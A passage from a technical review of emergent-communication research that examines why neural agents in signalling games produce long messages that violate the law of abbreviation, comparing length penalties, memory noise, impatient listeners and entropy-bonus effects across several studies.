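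Pressure towards brevity can also destroy a language that already works. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021), in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability on Neural-Agent Iterated Language*, had each generation of networks teach the next to describe paths on a grid, starting from a language with redundant markers. For every example, the teacher produced several descriptions and passed on only the shortest. The researchers expected the redundant markers to disappear, but the networks dropped entire phrases, such as the instruction to go left three steps, and listening accuracy collapsed within ten generations. The procedure did not check whether the shortest description was still understandable. The signalling game's original loss does penalise messages that the listener misunderstands, but a large enough length cost can outweigh that penalty.

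### Noise in the speaker's memory

A length penalty comes from outside the speaker, like the slow letter-by-letter sending in Kanwal and colleagues' experiment with alien objects. Ueda and Washio asked whether the pressure to be brief could instead come from inside the speaker. Psychologists think people hold words in a short-term buffer before saying them, and that its contents can decay or be disrupted. A long word would then be harder to produce even without an outside penalty.

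The researchers first tried giving the networks smaller hidden layers, but this made them difficult to train, so they used noise instead. After each symbol, they added a random number drawn from a normal distribution to every value in the LSTM's cell state, which carries information from step to step. They did this to the speaker in one experiment and to the listener in another. In a third, they left both cell states alone and replaced symbols at random on the way from speaker to listener, except the end symbol. They switched off all noise when testing the finished codes.

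Ueda and Washio calculated the rank correlation between the frequency of their 256 inputs and the length of the messages. A positive value means that more frequent inputs have longer messages. Under the law of abbreviation, the value would be negative.

| Noise | Strength | Rank correlation | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.327 | 11 of 16 |
| Speaker | standard deviation 0.25 | 0.113 | 7 of 16 |
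| Speaker | standard deviation 0.5 | 0.109 | 8 of 16 |
| Speaker | standard deviation 1 | 0.008 | 6 of 32 |
| Listener | standard deviation 0.25 | 0.273 | 7 of 16 |
| Listener | standard deviation 0.5 | 0.280 | 4 of 32 |
| Listener | standard deviation 1 | 0.268 | 5 of 16 |
| Channel | 1% of symbols replaced | 0.261 | 9 of 16 |
| Channel | 5% replaced | 0.236 | 6 of 32 |
| Channel | 10% replaced | 0.249 | 7 of 32 |

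Only speaker noise makes much difference. At its strongest it removes the relation between frequency and length altogether.

Ueda and Washio's explanation is that noise accumulates. The speaker receives the input only once, before the first symbol, and has to store it until the message ends. If the cell state kept everything, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each step would add up to a standard deviation of √t after t steps, about 1.7 after 3 symbols and 5.5 after 30. This is only a rough guide, because an LSTM can discard part of its memory. Late symbols would then depend less on the input and more on chance, and a speaker that left the information to the end would often send the wrong message. The symbol-replacement test supports this explanation, since the first halves of messages carry more information when the speaker's memory is noisy.

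Noise also accumulates in the listener's memory, but it does little harm there. It mostly blurs the early part of the message, which contains little information, and the informative symbols arrive just before the guess. Channel noise makes each symbol less reliable but does not build up over the message. The usual remedy is to repeat information, which favours longer messages. Accordingly, each symbol mattered less to the listener when the agents had trained with channel noise.

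Ueda and Washio call speaker noise a factor for the law, "or at least" something that moves codes closer to it. The weaker claim is safer, because even the strongest noise only brings the correlation between length and frequency to zero, which is also what random typing with 40 symbols gives. Noise penalises a message only when it causes mistakes. Once a message is short enough for the speaker to produce reliably, cutting it from six symbols to three gains almost nothing, so there is little reason to save the shortest messages for the most frequent inputs. A penalty on length would still reward that cut. Ueda and Washio themselves suspect that the pressure was too weak or that something in the architecture interfered.

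The low success rates may also bias the result. With the strongest speaker noise, 26 of 32 runs failed, so the correlation describes only the six that succeeded. Noise might eliminate the pairs that happened to develop long messages, without changing how the others behave. Selection alone probably doesn't explain the result, because channel noise at 10% caused nearly as many failures but left the correlation at 0.249. With speaker noise at 0.25, almost half the runs succeeded, yet the correlation had already fallen to 0.113. The paper's significance levels are weaker evidence than they appear, because they seem to treat the 256 messages within a run as independent.

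The experiment also put some outside pressure on length. To get the networks to learn, Ueda and Washio modified the entropy bonus and penalized every symbol beyond the thirtieth, with messages limited to 40 symbols. They acknowledge that this resembles the length penalty they wanted to avoid. The run without noise included both changes, so they cannot explain the differences in the table, but nobody knows whether speaker noise would have the same effect without them. Attempts to combine several kinds of noise failed because training became too unstable.

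### Other ways to make speaking costly

Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, modelled least effort without counting symbols. Their speaker described a picture of a coloured shape, and the listener had to find it among four pictures. The researchers added to the loss the speaker's own surprisal at each symbol it chose, summed over the message. A symbol adds to this sum only if the speaker gave it a probability below 1, so the pressure on length is indirect. The average message still fell from 11.0 symbols, the maximum, to 6.10, and accuracy hardly changed, from 0.99 to 0.98.

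In principle, the speaker could satisfy this term with long stretches of perfectly predictable padding. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) proposes similar penalties for a language model that learns by communicating, but it penalizes the number of tokens or the listener's surprisal. It avoids using the speaker's surprisal because that measure of effort would shift as the speaker learned.

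In the basic version of Rodríguez Luna and colleagues' game, shorter messages also came with lower accuracy on combinations of shape and colour that had never appeared in training. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.40, where guessing would give 0.25. Similar objects received less similar messages than before. Accuracy on new combinations rose slightly in a version with unequal object frequencies, and each figure averages only three runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The researchers did not report whether frequent objects got shorter messages.

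The time that communication takes is a more natural source of pressure to say less. In *Over-communicate no more*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) placed a listener in a maze that only the speaker could see in full. The speaker had four signals and a null message that carried no penalty, and both networks earned 1 point if the listener reached the goal within 100 steps. The researchers compared unpenalized messages, a fixed penalty for each signal, a penalty that rose during training, and what they called situated communication, in which the listener received a message only if it stood still for a step to ask for one.

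When messages carried no penalty, the speaker sent one at every step. With a fixed penalty, the successful pairs sent fewer messages, but few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably, because speakers stopped signalling before their signals meant anything. With a rising penalty, nearly all pairs learned, but they kept most of their old habits and sent only slightly fewer messages than pairs without a penalty. Situated communication gave the best results. A listener without memory that could see a few squares ahead made about 2.06 requests per maze, close to the minimum of 2, and made most of them at the junctions.

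The number of points lost doesn't seem to explain the difference. Future reward in this game shrinks by 1% per step, so standing still to ask loses about 0.01 points, the same as the smallest fixed penalty. But a pair that fails to reach the goal earns nothing whether or not the listener asks, so asking has effectively no downside until communication starts to help. A fixed penalty applies from the first signal. At 0.05 per signal, a speaker that signalled throughout a failed episode would lose 5 points before discounting, while success earns only 1. A high α causes the same problem, and an opportunity cost largely avoids it.

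These results support the general idea that communication becomes concise when it carries a penalty, but they are weaker evidence about the law of abbreviation. All messages in the maze were one symbol long, so the penalty affected how often the networks communicated, not which meanings got short forms. It also fell on the listener, which had to give up a move, rather than on the speaker. Kalinowska and colleagues planned to put both networks in the maze so that each would have to choose between acting and talking.

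The signals in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) come closer to the law, although they have no length. The speakers were simulated bodies that communicated by moving their joints, and the loss included the energy of the movement. The frequencies of the meanings roughly followed Zipf's law of frequencies. The most common meaning generally got the least energetic movement, but the rarer ones were often in the wrong order. With five meanings, the fourth and fifth have frequencies of about 11% and 9%, so swapping their movements barely changes the average energy. Message lengths in Chaabouni and colleagues' codes level off after the first 40 inputs for a similar reason.

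Bullard and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether networks could understand partners they had never trained with. In a simplified version with five meanings and ten signals that took increasing amounts of energy, pairs that had trained together succeeded about 97% of the time with or without the energy penalty. Speakers matched with unfamiliar listeners succeeded 15% of the time without the penalty and 58% with it. This is a modest success, since always guessing the most common meaning would give 44% and results varied widely between pairs. Still, it suggests that the law has a benefit beyond saving effort, because if everyone uses the signals that take the least energy for the most common meanings, strangers have some basis for guessing what a signal means.

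In *GlossoGen* (2026), Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues applied similar pressure to large language models, which already know a human language. Two models worked together to treat an imaginary alien, with one seeing the symptoms and the other holding the list of remedies. Each character they sent used up a second. With 2,000 seconds per round, they kept to English and usually succeeded. With 150 seconds, some pairs invented very compact codes, and one pair shortened a 29-word instruction to *@L12gA*. This happened mainly when the models could discuss their conventions between rounds without a character limit. Without those discussions, they generally failed with 150 seconds, so here too penalizing length was not enough by itself to produce a working short code.

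The budget in that experiment differs from a length penalty because the models gain nothing by finishing early. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets a limit on length and explicitly tells the models to develop an efficient language. When describing flags in 10 characters, they reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.79 in ordinary language. Both studies show that capable models can compress their messages on demand, but neither shows whether more frequent meanings get shorter forms.

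### Is the law put in by hand?

Chaabouni and colleagues describe their length cost as ad hoc, with good reason, because minimising average message length already means giving shorter messages to more frequent inputs. Suppose that input A is more frequent than input B but has a longer message. Swapping the two messages reduces E by (p_A − p_B)(l_A − l_B). If the listener understands both messages equally well, the swap lowers the loss, so no code that minimises L′ with perfect accuracy can break the law.

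Every symbol carries the same penalty, whichever input it describes. Length becomes related to frequency only because frequent inputs incur the penalty more often. This is Zipf's hypothesis, and it could have failed here, because training doesn't always find the minimum of its objective, as the code of 7.22 symbols shows, and when the penalty is high it finds no working code at all. The experiment therefore shows that a uniform penalty per symbol, together with a need to be understood, is enough to produce the law of abbreviation in networks that otherwise violate it.

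A penalty on length is also not obviously less realistic than no penalty. People spend time and energy on every sound they make, and Kanwal and colleagues also had to impose a delay per letter on their human participants. The weakness is that α is a free parameter. Nobody has measured how much the effort of saying a syllable matters to a speaker relative to being misunderstood, and an experimenter can move the average length from near the maximum to near the optimum by adjusting α. A match with English at some value of α would therefore be weak evidence about English.

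A penalty that arises from the task leaves less to the experimenter's choice. Bullard and colleagues argue that energy use is such a penalty because every physical agent has to spend energy, though they still had to decide how heavily to weigh it against accuracy. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) reviews a cleaner example, the robots of Floreano and colleagues (2007). The robots could emit light that helped others find food, but only a few could feed at the same time, so signalling attracted competitors. The researchers did not have to set a penalty for signalling because the shortage of space around the food created one. Nobody seems to have built an equivalent for message length, in which long words are a disadvantage only because the situation changes while the speaker is still talking.

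The success of the length penalty shows that speakers in the basic game lack a reason to be brief, but it doesn't explain why their messages are long. A large enough penalty, even a perfectly natural one, would shorten messages whatever made them long, whether that was the way an untrained listener responds to them, the listener guessing only after the end symbol, or the entropy bonus.

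## Second explanation: listeners have no reason to decide early

A length penalty encourages the speaker to be brief, but the speaker can safely drop only the symbols the listener doesn't need. In the basic game, this padding is awkwardly placed at the front of the message, with the information at the end. Rita and colleagues argue that the listener causes this arrangement, and that an efficient code therefore requires changes to both networks.

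### Why the information comes last

The standard listener makes one guess, after the end symbol, and the loss depends only on that guess. A symbol that identifies the input is therefore as useful to the loss in position 29 as in position 1. The listener's memory probably makes late positions better. An LSTM changes its internal state with every symbol, so 25 further symbols can degrade the information from the first few, and an untrained listener should learn more easily from recent symbols.

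A speaker shortens a message by emitting the end symbol sooner, which cuts symbols from the end. In the invented message 4 4 4 2 9 for input 212, the listener depends on the 2 and the 9. If the speaker happens to stop two symbols early during training, the listener reads only 4 4 4 and cannot tell input 212 from any other input whose message starts that way. The loss rises, so training makes the short version less probable.

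The listener would still understand the message 4 4 4 2 9 without the three 4s, but to drop them the speaker would have to start with 2, follow it with 9 and then stop, all in the same attempt. Trial and error rarely finds several changes at once. If the message were 2 9 4 4 4, the speaker could shorten it to 2 9 just by stopping early, and the listener would still understand.

### A guess after every symbol

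Rita and colleagues call their system LazImpa, for its "lazy" speaker and "impatient" listener. Both are still LSTMs. The impatient listener converts its internal state into probabilities for the 1,000 inputs after every symbol, using the same output layer each time. Training then minimizes the average loss over all these guesses:

L_imp = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n

Here Lₖ is the ordinary loss for the guess after k symbols, and n is the length of the message including the end symbol. When the researchers test the finished code, they count only the guess after the end symbol, as in the basic game.

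Suppose a message has three symbols: a 7 that identifies the input, a 4 that appears in every message, and the end symbol. Before the listener reads the 7, it gives the correct input a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.61. After reading it, the listener gives the correct input 90%, for a loss of 0.11.

| Message | Loss after symbol 1 | Loss after symbol 2 | Loss after end symbol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
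| 7 4 end | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 7 end | 4.61 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.61 |

A standard listener has a loss of 0.11 for both messages. The averaged loss is about fifteen times higher when the 7 comes second.

The speaker learns from the same average, and only the speaker can move information to an earlier position. When it happens to send a message that starts with the informative symbol, the loss is lower, so it becomes more likely to send that message again.

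### A length cost that starts late

The speaker's length cost has the same form as the one that Chaabouni and colleagues used, α multiplied by the number of symbols, but α now depends on how well the pair communicates:

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

Accuracy is the share of rounds in which the listener guesses correctly. Raising it to the power of 45 keeps the cost close to zero until communication nearly always succeeds:

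| Accuracy | Cost per symbol (α) | Cost of a 30-symbol message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.0099 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0636 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.1000 | 3.00 |

The length penalty grows about 73-fold between an accuracy of 0.90 and 0.99. Frequent inputs dominate this measure of accuracy, so the penalty starts even later than it appears from the table. A pair of agents that communicates only the 473 most common inputs correctly already scores 0.90, where the penalty is still negligible.

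The aim is to let the speaker explore long messages first, which Rita and colleagues compare to babbling, and to shorten them only once the listener understands them. This is because a heavy penalty on length early in training teaches the speaker to say nothing. The penalty also falls if shorter messages cause misunderstandings. When accuracy drops from 0.99 to 0.95, the penalty per symbol drops by 84%.

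Even at perfect accuracy, the penalty is only 0.1 per symbol, a fifth of the 0.5 in the main 2019 experiment. The researchers picked the exponent and the divisor by hand. They say other schedules would also work, provided the pair communicates successfully before the penalty begins.

### How close the code comes to human language

Rita and colleagues trained six pairs with 40 symbols and a length limit of 30, and all six succeeded. The results, averaged over the pairs, were:

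| Code | Mean length, inputs weighted equally | Frequency-weighted mean length (E) | Informative symbols per message | Information density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speaker and listener | 29.6 | 29.91 | 3.33 | 11% |
| LazImpa | 5.49 | 3.78 | 2.67 | 60% |
| Four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | – | – |
| Optimal code | 2.96 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 100% |

The LazImpa code obeys the law of abbreviation, since fewer than 1 in 100,000 shuffles have an E as low as the code's. The informative symbols have moved from the end of the message to the beginning.

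The frequencies of individual symbols also resemble those of letters in human languages, and the long runs of one symbol disappear. The training does not reward this resemblance. A code that used all its symbols equally often could be shorter, because it would use more of the possible short messages. Rita and colleagues estimate that the uneven use of symbols accounts for much of the remaining inefficiency. The impatient listener needs to read 2.74 symbols on average before it guesses correctly, compared with 2.50 for an optimal code with an equally limited range of symbols.

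The close match in length owes something to the settings. When the researchers varied them, with three runs for each combination, the law held every time but the lengths changed:

| Alphabet size | Length limit | Mean length, inputs weighted equally | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 5.49 | 3.78 |
| 40 | 20 | 4.36 | 3.12 |
| 30 | 30 | 6.49 | 4.14 |
| 20 | 30 | 7.91 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 30 | 10.82 | 6.54 |

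Lowering the length limit from 30 to 20 makes the messages about a fifth shorter, although almost no message in the finished code should come near either limit. Human words have no such limit, so there is no correct value. The alphabet of 40 is easier to defend, as an average over the four languages. But the English word list has about 30 characters, and with 30 symbols the networks' E is 4.14, compared with 3.68 for English. Human word lengths also vary more among words of similar frequency. The results show that networks can develop a code in the same range as human vocabularies, but the agreement between 5.49 and 5.46 is partly luck.

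### One change at a time

To find out which of the two changes mattered, Rita and colleagues also trained pairs with only one of them:

| Speaker | Listener | Typical message length | Law of abbreviation | Position of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | close to 30 | reversed | end |
| Length cost | Standard | close to 30 | reversed | end |
| Standard | Impatient | about 20 | holds | beginning |
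| Length cost | Impatient | about 5.5 | holds | beginning |

The length penalty had almost no effect with a standard listener. Once the pairs learned to communicate with long messages, the penalty began to rise. Shortening the messages then removed the informative symbols at the end, so accuracy fell and the penalty switched off again. The pairs stayed in the exploration phase and ended up with nearly the same code as pairs trained without a length penalty.

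This failure depends on the schedule. In the 2019 experiment, a constant cost of 0.5 shortened messages and restored the law with a standard listener, so the failure does not show that a length cost works only with an impatient listener.

Impatience had the larger effect. With no penalty on length, messages grew to about 20 symbols and stopped there, and more frequent inputs had shorter messages. Information was distributed much as in the full system, but the messages never got shorter while accuracy stayed high.

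Later accounts tend to overlook this result. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (Ueda and Taniguchi, 2023) lists impatience among the biases proposed to explain the anti-efficient code, but it also cites Rita and colleagues for the claim that the law requires a length penalty. The summary table in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* likewise lists only the penalty as the source of the law. In the experiment, an impatient listener was enough to produce the law, and the penalty brought messages down to human length. The evidence for the law without the penalty is a plot of message length against frequency, since Rita and colleagues report the shuffle test only for the standard and full systems.

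The averaged loss does not penalise length, so it is not obvious why impatience should produce the law. The averaging itself may be the reason. If the listener guesses badly at first and well later, every extra symbol at the end adds another good guess and lowers the average. The reduction is larger for inputs with worse early guesses, which tend to be the rare ones because an uncertain listener favours common inputs. A listener that knows only the frequencies has a loss of 2.0 on the most common input and 8.9 on the rarest. Rare inputs would therefore gain more from long messages, which is consistent with the law.

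The same arithmetic may explain why messages stop growing. Suppose the listener's first guess has a loss of 2.3 and all later guesses are nearly perfect. Lengthening the message from 3 symbols to 4 lowers the average loss by 0.19, but going from 20 to 21 lowers it by only 0.005. An untrained speaker already averages 21 symbols with this alphabet, so there may be little pressure to lengthen or shorten messages from there. This account follows from the formula, but Rita and colleagues did not test it.

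Impatience also made training steadier. Rita and colleagues found that the average squared change in accuracy from one training episode to the next was more than ten times smaller with an impatient listener. A listener corrected after every symbol has more to learn from than one corrected only at the end.

That advantage does not seem to carry over to harder games. Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, gave the same averaged reward to networks that had already learned a miniature language with nine-word sentences. The networks came to prefer word orders that keep a verb close to its subject and object, but they were harder to train, requiring a larger size and a learning rate ten times lower. Training failed with GRUs, a relative of the LSTM, and also failed with simpler networks on the full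 range of meanings. In that game the listener must recover several parts of a meaning, and the first two words often leave some of them undetermined.

### Impatience and human comprehension

Rita and colleagues based the impatient listener on the way people understand speech. According to *Understanding words in context*, listeners update their hypotheses about a word with each sound they hear. King and Wedel's *Greater Early Disambiguating Information for Less-Probable Words* (2020) gives the example of *vacuum*. The initial *v* rules out most English words, while the final *m* adds little because the listener has probably recognised the word already.

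People also start interpreting a sentence before it ends, which sometimes misleads them. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Dynamic Updating of Native Language* discusses the sentence "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid." Most readers take *warned* as the main verb and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach *conducted*. Waiting for the end of the sentence would avoid the mistake but take longer.

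Psycholinguists disagree about how much of this is prediction. Some see prediction as a helpful and perhaps optional extra that lets people do some of the work of comprehension early. Others think comprehension consists largely of keeping track of how probable each interpretation is. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* supports the second view. It finds that a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is considerably harder to process than one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If prediction were only an extra, the two should be about equally hard, because readers would expect neither.

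The impatient listener fits that second view quite well, since it assigns a probability to every input at every point in the message. Its training loss is less realistic because it gives the guess after the first symbol the same weight as the guess after the last, whereas people who misjudge the start of a word can usually correct themselves within a moment. Human listeners can also draw on the rest of the conversation, while every message in the game arrives without context.

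The larger difference between the game and human conversation is the speaker's incentive to put information early. The speaking network has this incentive because both networks share the averaged loss. Human listeners interpret words sound by sound, but that alone doesn't give speakers a reason to put information early. A human speaker might benefit from a quick reply or fewer interruptions, but the size of that benefit is as uncertain as the effort of saying a syllable. The impatient listener therefore has the same weakness as the length penalty, because the experimenter decides how much it counts.

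If listeners' habits have shaped vocabularies, words should carry more information at the beginning than at the end. Many studies tested this by measuring how predictable each sound is from the sounds before it, and found that later sounds are more predictable. Pimentel, Cotterell and Roark (2021), in *Disambiguatory Signals are Stronger in Word-initial Positions*, point out that later sounds have more context to predict them from, so this method almost guarantees that result. When they ran the same analysis on words read backwards, the ends of words appeared to carry more information.

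They therefore measured how surprising each sound is given all the sounds before and after it in the word. This is similar to the test for informative symbols. Beginnings were more informative than endings in 82 of 151 languages. Human words do tend toward the pattern expected from impatient listeners, but much less consistently than the LazImpa codes. The study also doesn't establish the cause, since constraints on pronunciation could produce the same pattern.

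King and Wedel found that in 20 languages, rarer words tend to become distinguishable from all others earlier, relative to their length. In their English data, no other word starts with the same two sounds as *thwart*, while *story* competes with *stork* and *storm* until its last sound. Listeners expect rare words less, so early information is more useful for identifying them. It is not known whether LazImpa codes share this pattern.

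### The leftover symbols

LazImpa messages still contain symbols that the listener does not need. Not counting the end symbol, they average 4.49 symbols, of which 2.67 are informative. Most of the others come after the informative ones.

The test for informative symbols changes only one symbol at a time, so it can miss symbols that carry the same information as each other. The impatient listener's intermediate guesses offer a separate check. Rita and colleagues found that it first guesses correctly after 2.74 symbols on average, and that all its later guesses are correct too. That average is close to the number of informative symbols the test found, so the later symbols do seem to be redundant.

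Rita and colleagues compare them to the ends of human words, which often come after the listener has recognised the word. The comparison works better for long words than for short ones. In a study by Luce (1986) that Pimentel and colleagues cite, only 41% of words could be identified before their last sound, and 19% could not be identified until they ended because they also begin longer words, as *cat* begins *cats*.

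Redundant endings are also useful to people because speech is noisy, and later sounds help listeners work out earlier ones they heard badly. The signalling game has no noise, so its leftover symbols must have another cause.

Messages contain uninformative symbols partly because the pressure on rare inputs is weak, as it was with the constant length cost. When Rita and colleagues made all inputs equally common, the number of uninformative symbols per message fell from about 1.8 to 0.7, and information density rose from 60% to 81%.

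The averaged loss may account for some of the remainder, because it rewards padding at the end even with a length penalty. Suppose again that the listener's first guess has a loss of 2.3, that the loss falls to zero from the second symbol on, and that the length penalty is at its maximum of 0.1 per symbol. Three symbols, including the end symbol, would be enough, and the total loss would be 2.3/3 + 0.3, or about 1.07. Two unnecessary symbols would lower it to 2.3/5 + 0.5 = 0.96. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them would remove this reward. If the leftover symbols then disappeared, they would be a by-product of the formula, with little bearing on why human words have redundant endings.

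## Third explanation: the training objective favours long messages

The training objective may favour long messages regardless of how lazy the speaker is or how impatient the listener is. Ueda and Washio suspected the entropy bonus, the term that keeps the speaker's choice of symbols random so that the speaker explores. Ueda and Taniguchi later argued more broadly that the usual objective contains a hidden assumption about which messages are likely, and that under this assumption nearly all messages are as long as the rules allow.

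### How the entropy bonus delays the end symbol

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. With 40 symbols, it ranges from 0, when the speaker is certain to pick a particular symbol, to ln 40, or about 3.69, when all symbols are equally likely. The entropy bonus is the average entropy over the steps of a message, multiplied by a coefficient. Chaabouni and colleagues tried coefficients of 1, 1.5 and 2.

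Ueda and Washio consider the step at which the speaker has learned to stop. If the speaker has a six-symbol message for some input, the end symbol is very probable at step six, so the entropy at that step is low. The bonus rewards the speaker for raising the entropy, which requires moving probability from the end symbol to the other 39 symbols. This makes the message more likely to continue past step six.

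In a rough calculation, the entropy is 0.38 if the end symbol has a probability of 95% and the other symbols share the rest equally, and 2.52 if the end symbol's probability is 50%. Averaged over six steps, the difference adds about 0.36 to the bonus when the coefficient is 1. The bonus also encourages randomness at the first five steps, but a wrong symbol there can mislead the listener and raise the loss, while an extra symbol at the end may do little harm.

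Testing could magnify the effect, because the speaker's randomness is switched off and a message ends only where the end symbol is more probable than any other. If the bonus makes another symbol more probable than the end symbol at some point in a message, a speaker that often stops there during training will never stop there in the test.

To counter this side effect, Ueda and Washio replaced the plain average with a weighted one in which each step counts half as much as the step before. In a six-symbol message, the last step then has 1/63 of the total weight instead of 1/6, so the speaker earns about 0.03 instead of 0.36 for the same hesitation about stopping. The speaker is still rewarded for exploring at the start of the message.

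They also suspected the length limit. Because the program ends any message that reaches it, a speaker can succeed without ever learning to stop. This was the reason for their penalty on symbols after the thirtieth, which acts as a soft limit. They tested the two changes before adding any noise:

| Training | Message length | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonus | close to 30 | 16 of 16 |
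| Decayed bonus | shorter | 7 of 16 |
| Ordinary bonus, soft limit | longer than with the decayed bonus | 6 of 16 |
| Decayed bonus, soft limit | similar to the decayed bonus alone | 11 of 16 |

The decayed bonus shortened the messages, and the soft limit barely changed their length. The shortening is the most direct evidence that the entropy bonus lengthens messages, but the lengths come only from successful runs, and the decayed bonus caused more than half of its runs to fail. Less exploration at later positions probably made the game harder to learn.

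The noise-free baseline in the noise experiments included both changes, and its shorter codes still broke the law of abbreviation. So the entropy bonus seems to explain part of why messages are long in general, but not why frequent inputs get the longest ones.

### The game as a variational autoencoder

Ueda and Taniguchi's argument starts from the autoencoder, a standard machine learning tool made of two networks. The encoder is trained to compress each input into a code, and the decoder to reconstruct the input from the code alone. The signalling game has the same structure, with the speaker as encoder, the message as code and the listener as decoder.

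A variational autoencoder adds a prior, which is a probability distribution over codes that does not depend on the input. The prior and the decoder together form a model of how the data could arise: draw a code from the prior, then let the decoder turn it into an input. The encoder works in the opposite direction and estimates which codes could have produced a given input. In the terms of the game, training maximizes

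log R(x|m) − D(S, P)

averaged over inputs x and the messages m that the speaker sends for them. R(x|m) is the probability that the listener gives to the correct input, so the first term is the game's ordinary loss with the sign reversed. S is the speaker's distribution over messages for that input, and P is the message prior. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log S(m|x) − log P(m) over the speaker's messages. It is zero if the speaker draws its messages exactly as the prior does, and it grows as the speaker concentrates on messages that are improbable under the prior.

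The two terms conflict because the speaker needs different messages for different inputs to be understood, while the divergence pulls the messages for every input towards the same distribution. A variant called the beta-VAE multiplies D by a weight β, which sets the balance between the two terms.

The usual signalling game has no prior over messages in its objective, but Ueda and Taniguchi show that it behaves as if it had a uniform one. If there are N possible messages, a uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/N, so adding log P(m) to the objective adds −log N whichever message the speaker sends. Adding a constant does not change the direction of training, so maximizing log R(x|m) is the same as maximizing log R(x|m) + log P(m) under this prior.

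Equal probabilities for messages imply very unequal probabilities for lengths. In an alphabet of size a, one symbol is the end symbol and the other a − 1 can fill the positions before it. There are therefore (a − 1)^(k − 1) messages of length k, and the prior probability of length k is proportional to

exp(γk), where γ = log(a − 1)

With 40 symbols, γ is about 3.66, and each length is 39 times more probable than the length one symbol shorter. There are about 1/38 as many shorter messages as messages of the maximum length, so 38/39 of all messages, or 97.4%, are that long.

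A penalty of α per symbol has the same effect as changing this prior to one proportional to exp(−α|m|), where |m| is the message's length. The probability of length k then becomes proportional to exp((γ − α)k), so longer lengths remain more probable if α is smaller than γ, and shorter lengths become more probable if it is larger.

Ueda and Taniguchi conclude that emergent codes are inefficient arguably because of this unnatural prior. They call their account "an *additional interpretation* rather than a rebuttal" of the explanations based on laziness, impatience and limited memory, and they expect both the prior and the networks' biases to matter.

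Their derivation also connects the length cost to random typing. When α is larger than γ and messages have no maximum length, the prior is exactly the distribution of messages that a monkey would produce at a typewriter. Each ordinary key has a probability of e^(−α), and the end key has the remaining probability. With α = log 40, every key has a probability of 1/40. The term meant to represent a lazy speaker is then equivalent to a pull towards random typing, so the effort and chance explanations share a formula here. Ueda and Taniguchi suggest that the length cost may not make the speaker sensitive to length, since the monkey is equally likely to stop at every step. The equivalence fails for smaller costs such as α = 0.5, where the probabilities of the 39 ordinary keys would add up to 23.7, well above the maximum of 1.

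### Does the prior set the length?

A uniform prior adds only a constant to the objective, so it can lengthen messages only in combination with the entropy term. With N equally probable messages, the divergence equals log N minus the entropy of the speaker's choice of whole messages. Minimizing the divergence therefore makes that choice as random as possible, and a speaker that chose uniformly among all messages would nearly always send one of the maximum length.

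The incentive to send long messages could be very strong. Suppose the listener needs only the first two symbols of a message and ignores the rest. A speaker that sends those two and stops has no entropy. If it instead fills the next 27 positions with random symbols and ends at the limit of 30, each random symbol adds log 39, or 3.66, for a total of about 99. A pair that does not communicate at all has an average loss of only about 5.2 in the game with 1,000 inputs. A length penalty would have to exceed 3.66 per symbol to discourage this padding, or log 999 (6.91) with an alphabet of 1,000 symbols.

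In the 2019 experiments, much smaller length penalties were enough to make messages short and consistent with the law of abbreviation: α = 0.5 with 40 symbols and α = 1 with 1,000. At those penalties, the implicit prior still puts 95.8% and 99.7% of its probability, respectively, on messages of the maximum length. If the speaker had been following this prior, the penalty should hardly have shortened its messages.

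The likely reason is that the entropy bonus used in practice differs from the entropy term in the theory. Ueda and Taniguchi acknowledge that the two are not mathematically equal but consider them similar enough because both encourage exploration. They do not compare their threshold with the 2019 costs. The following comparison is not in their paper, but their formulas suggest that the difference greatly affects message length.

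The theory sums entropy over all steps, whereas the usual entropy bonus averages it. In the example with two informative symbols and an end symbol, the speaker's entropy starts at zero. One random padding symbol raises the average over four steps to 3.66/4, or 0.92. A second adds 0.55 and a third only 0.37. A length penalty of 0.5 per symbol would therefore exceed the gain from the third padding symbol at a coefficient of 1, and from the fifth at a coefficient of 2. Under the theory's sum, each padding symbol adds 3.66, however many there already are.

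The training method weakens the incentive further. The usual entropy bonus, as Ueda and Taniguchi write it, changes the speaker's probabilities at each step while taking the earlier symbols as given. It does not credit the decision to continue with the entropy of later steps, whereas the theoretical term does, because the entropy of a whole message includes the entropy of those steps.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, tested this distinction in simulated control tasks unrelated to communication. In the simplest task, an agent moves left or right along a chain of five positions and loses 0.05 reward per step until it reaches the end. When entropy counted as part of the reward, a random agent gained about 0.14 per step from it, so staying in the chain was worth more than finishing. With a fixed entropy weight, the agent hardly ever learned to finish.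 When entropy only adjusted the choice at each step, the agent learned to finish reliably.

Yu and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated walking robot. When entropy was part of the reward, the robot at one stage did the splits and stayed there, which prolonged the episode and increased its total entropy reward. A speaker's end symbol corresponds to ending the episode. The study used a different algorithm and continuous movements, so its results do not give an effect size for the signalling game. They do show that an entropy reward can make an agent avoid ending an episode in a setting where a step-by-step entropy term does not.

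The averaged bonus still affects length, as Ueda and Washio argued, but it pulls towards a different target. It is highest when all symbols are equally likely at every step, which is how an untrained speaker behaves. The entropy in the theory is highest when all messages are equally likely. With a length limit of 30, the two targets imply very different average lengths for small alphabets:

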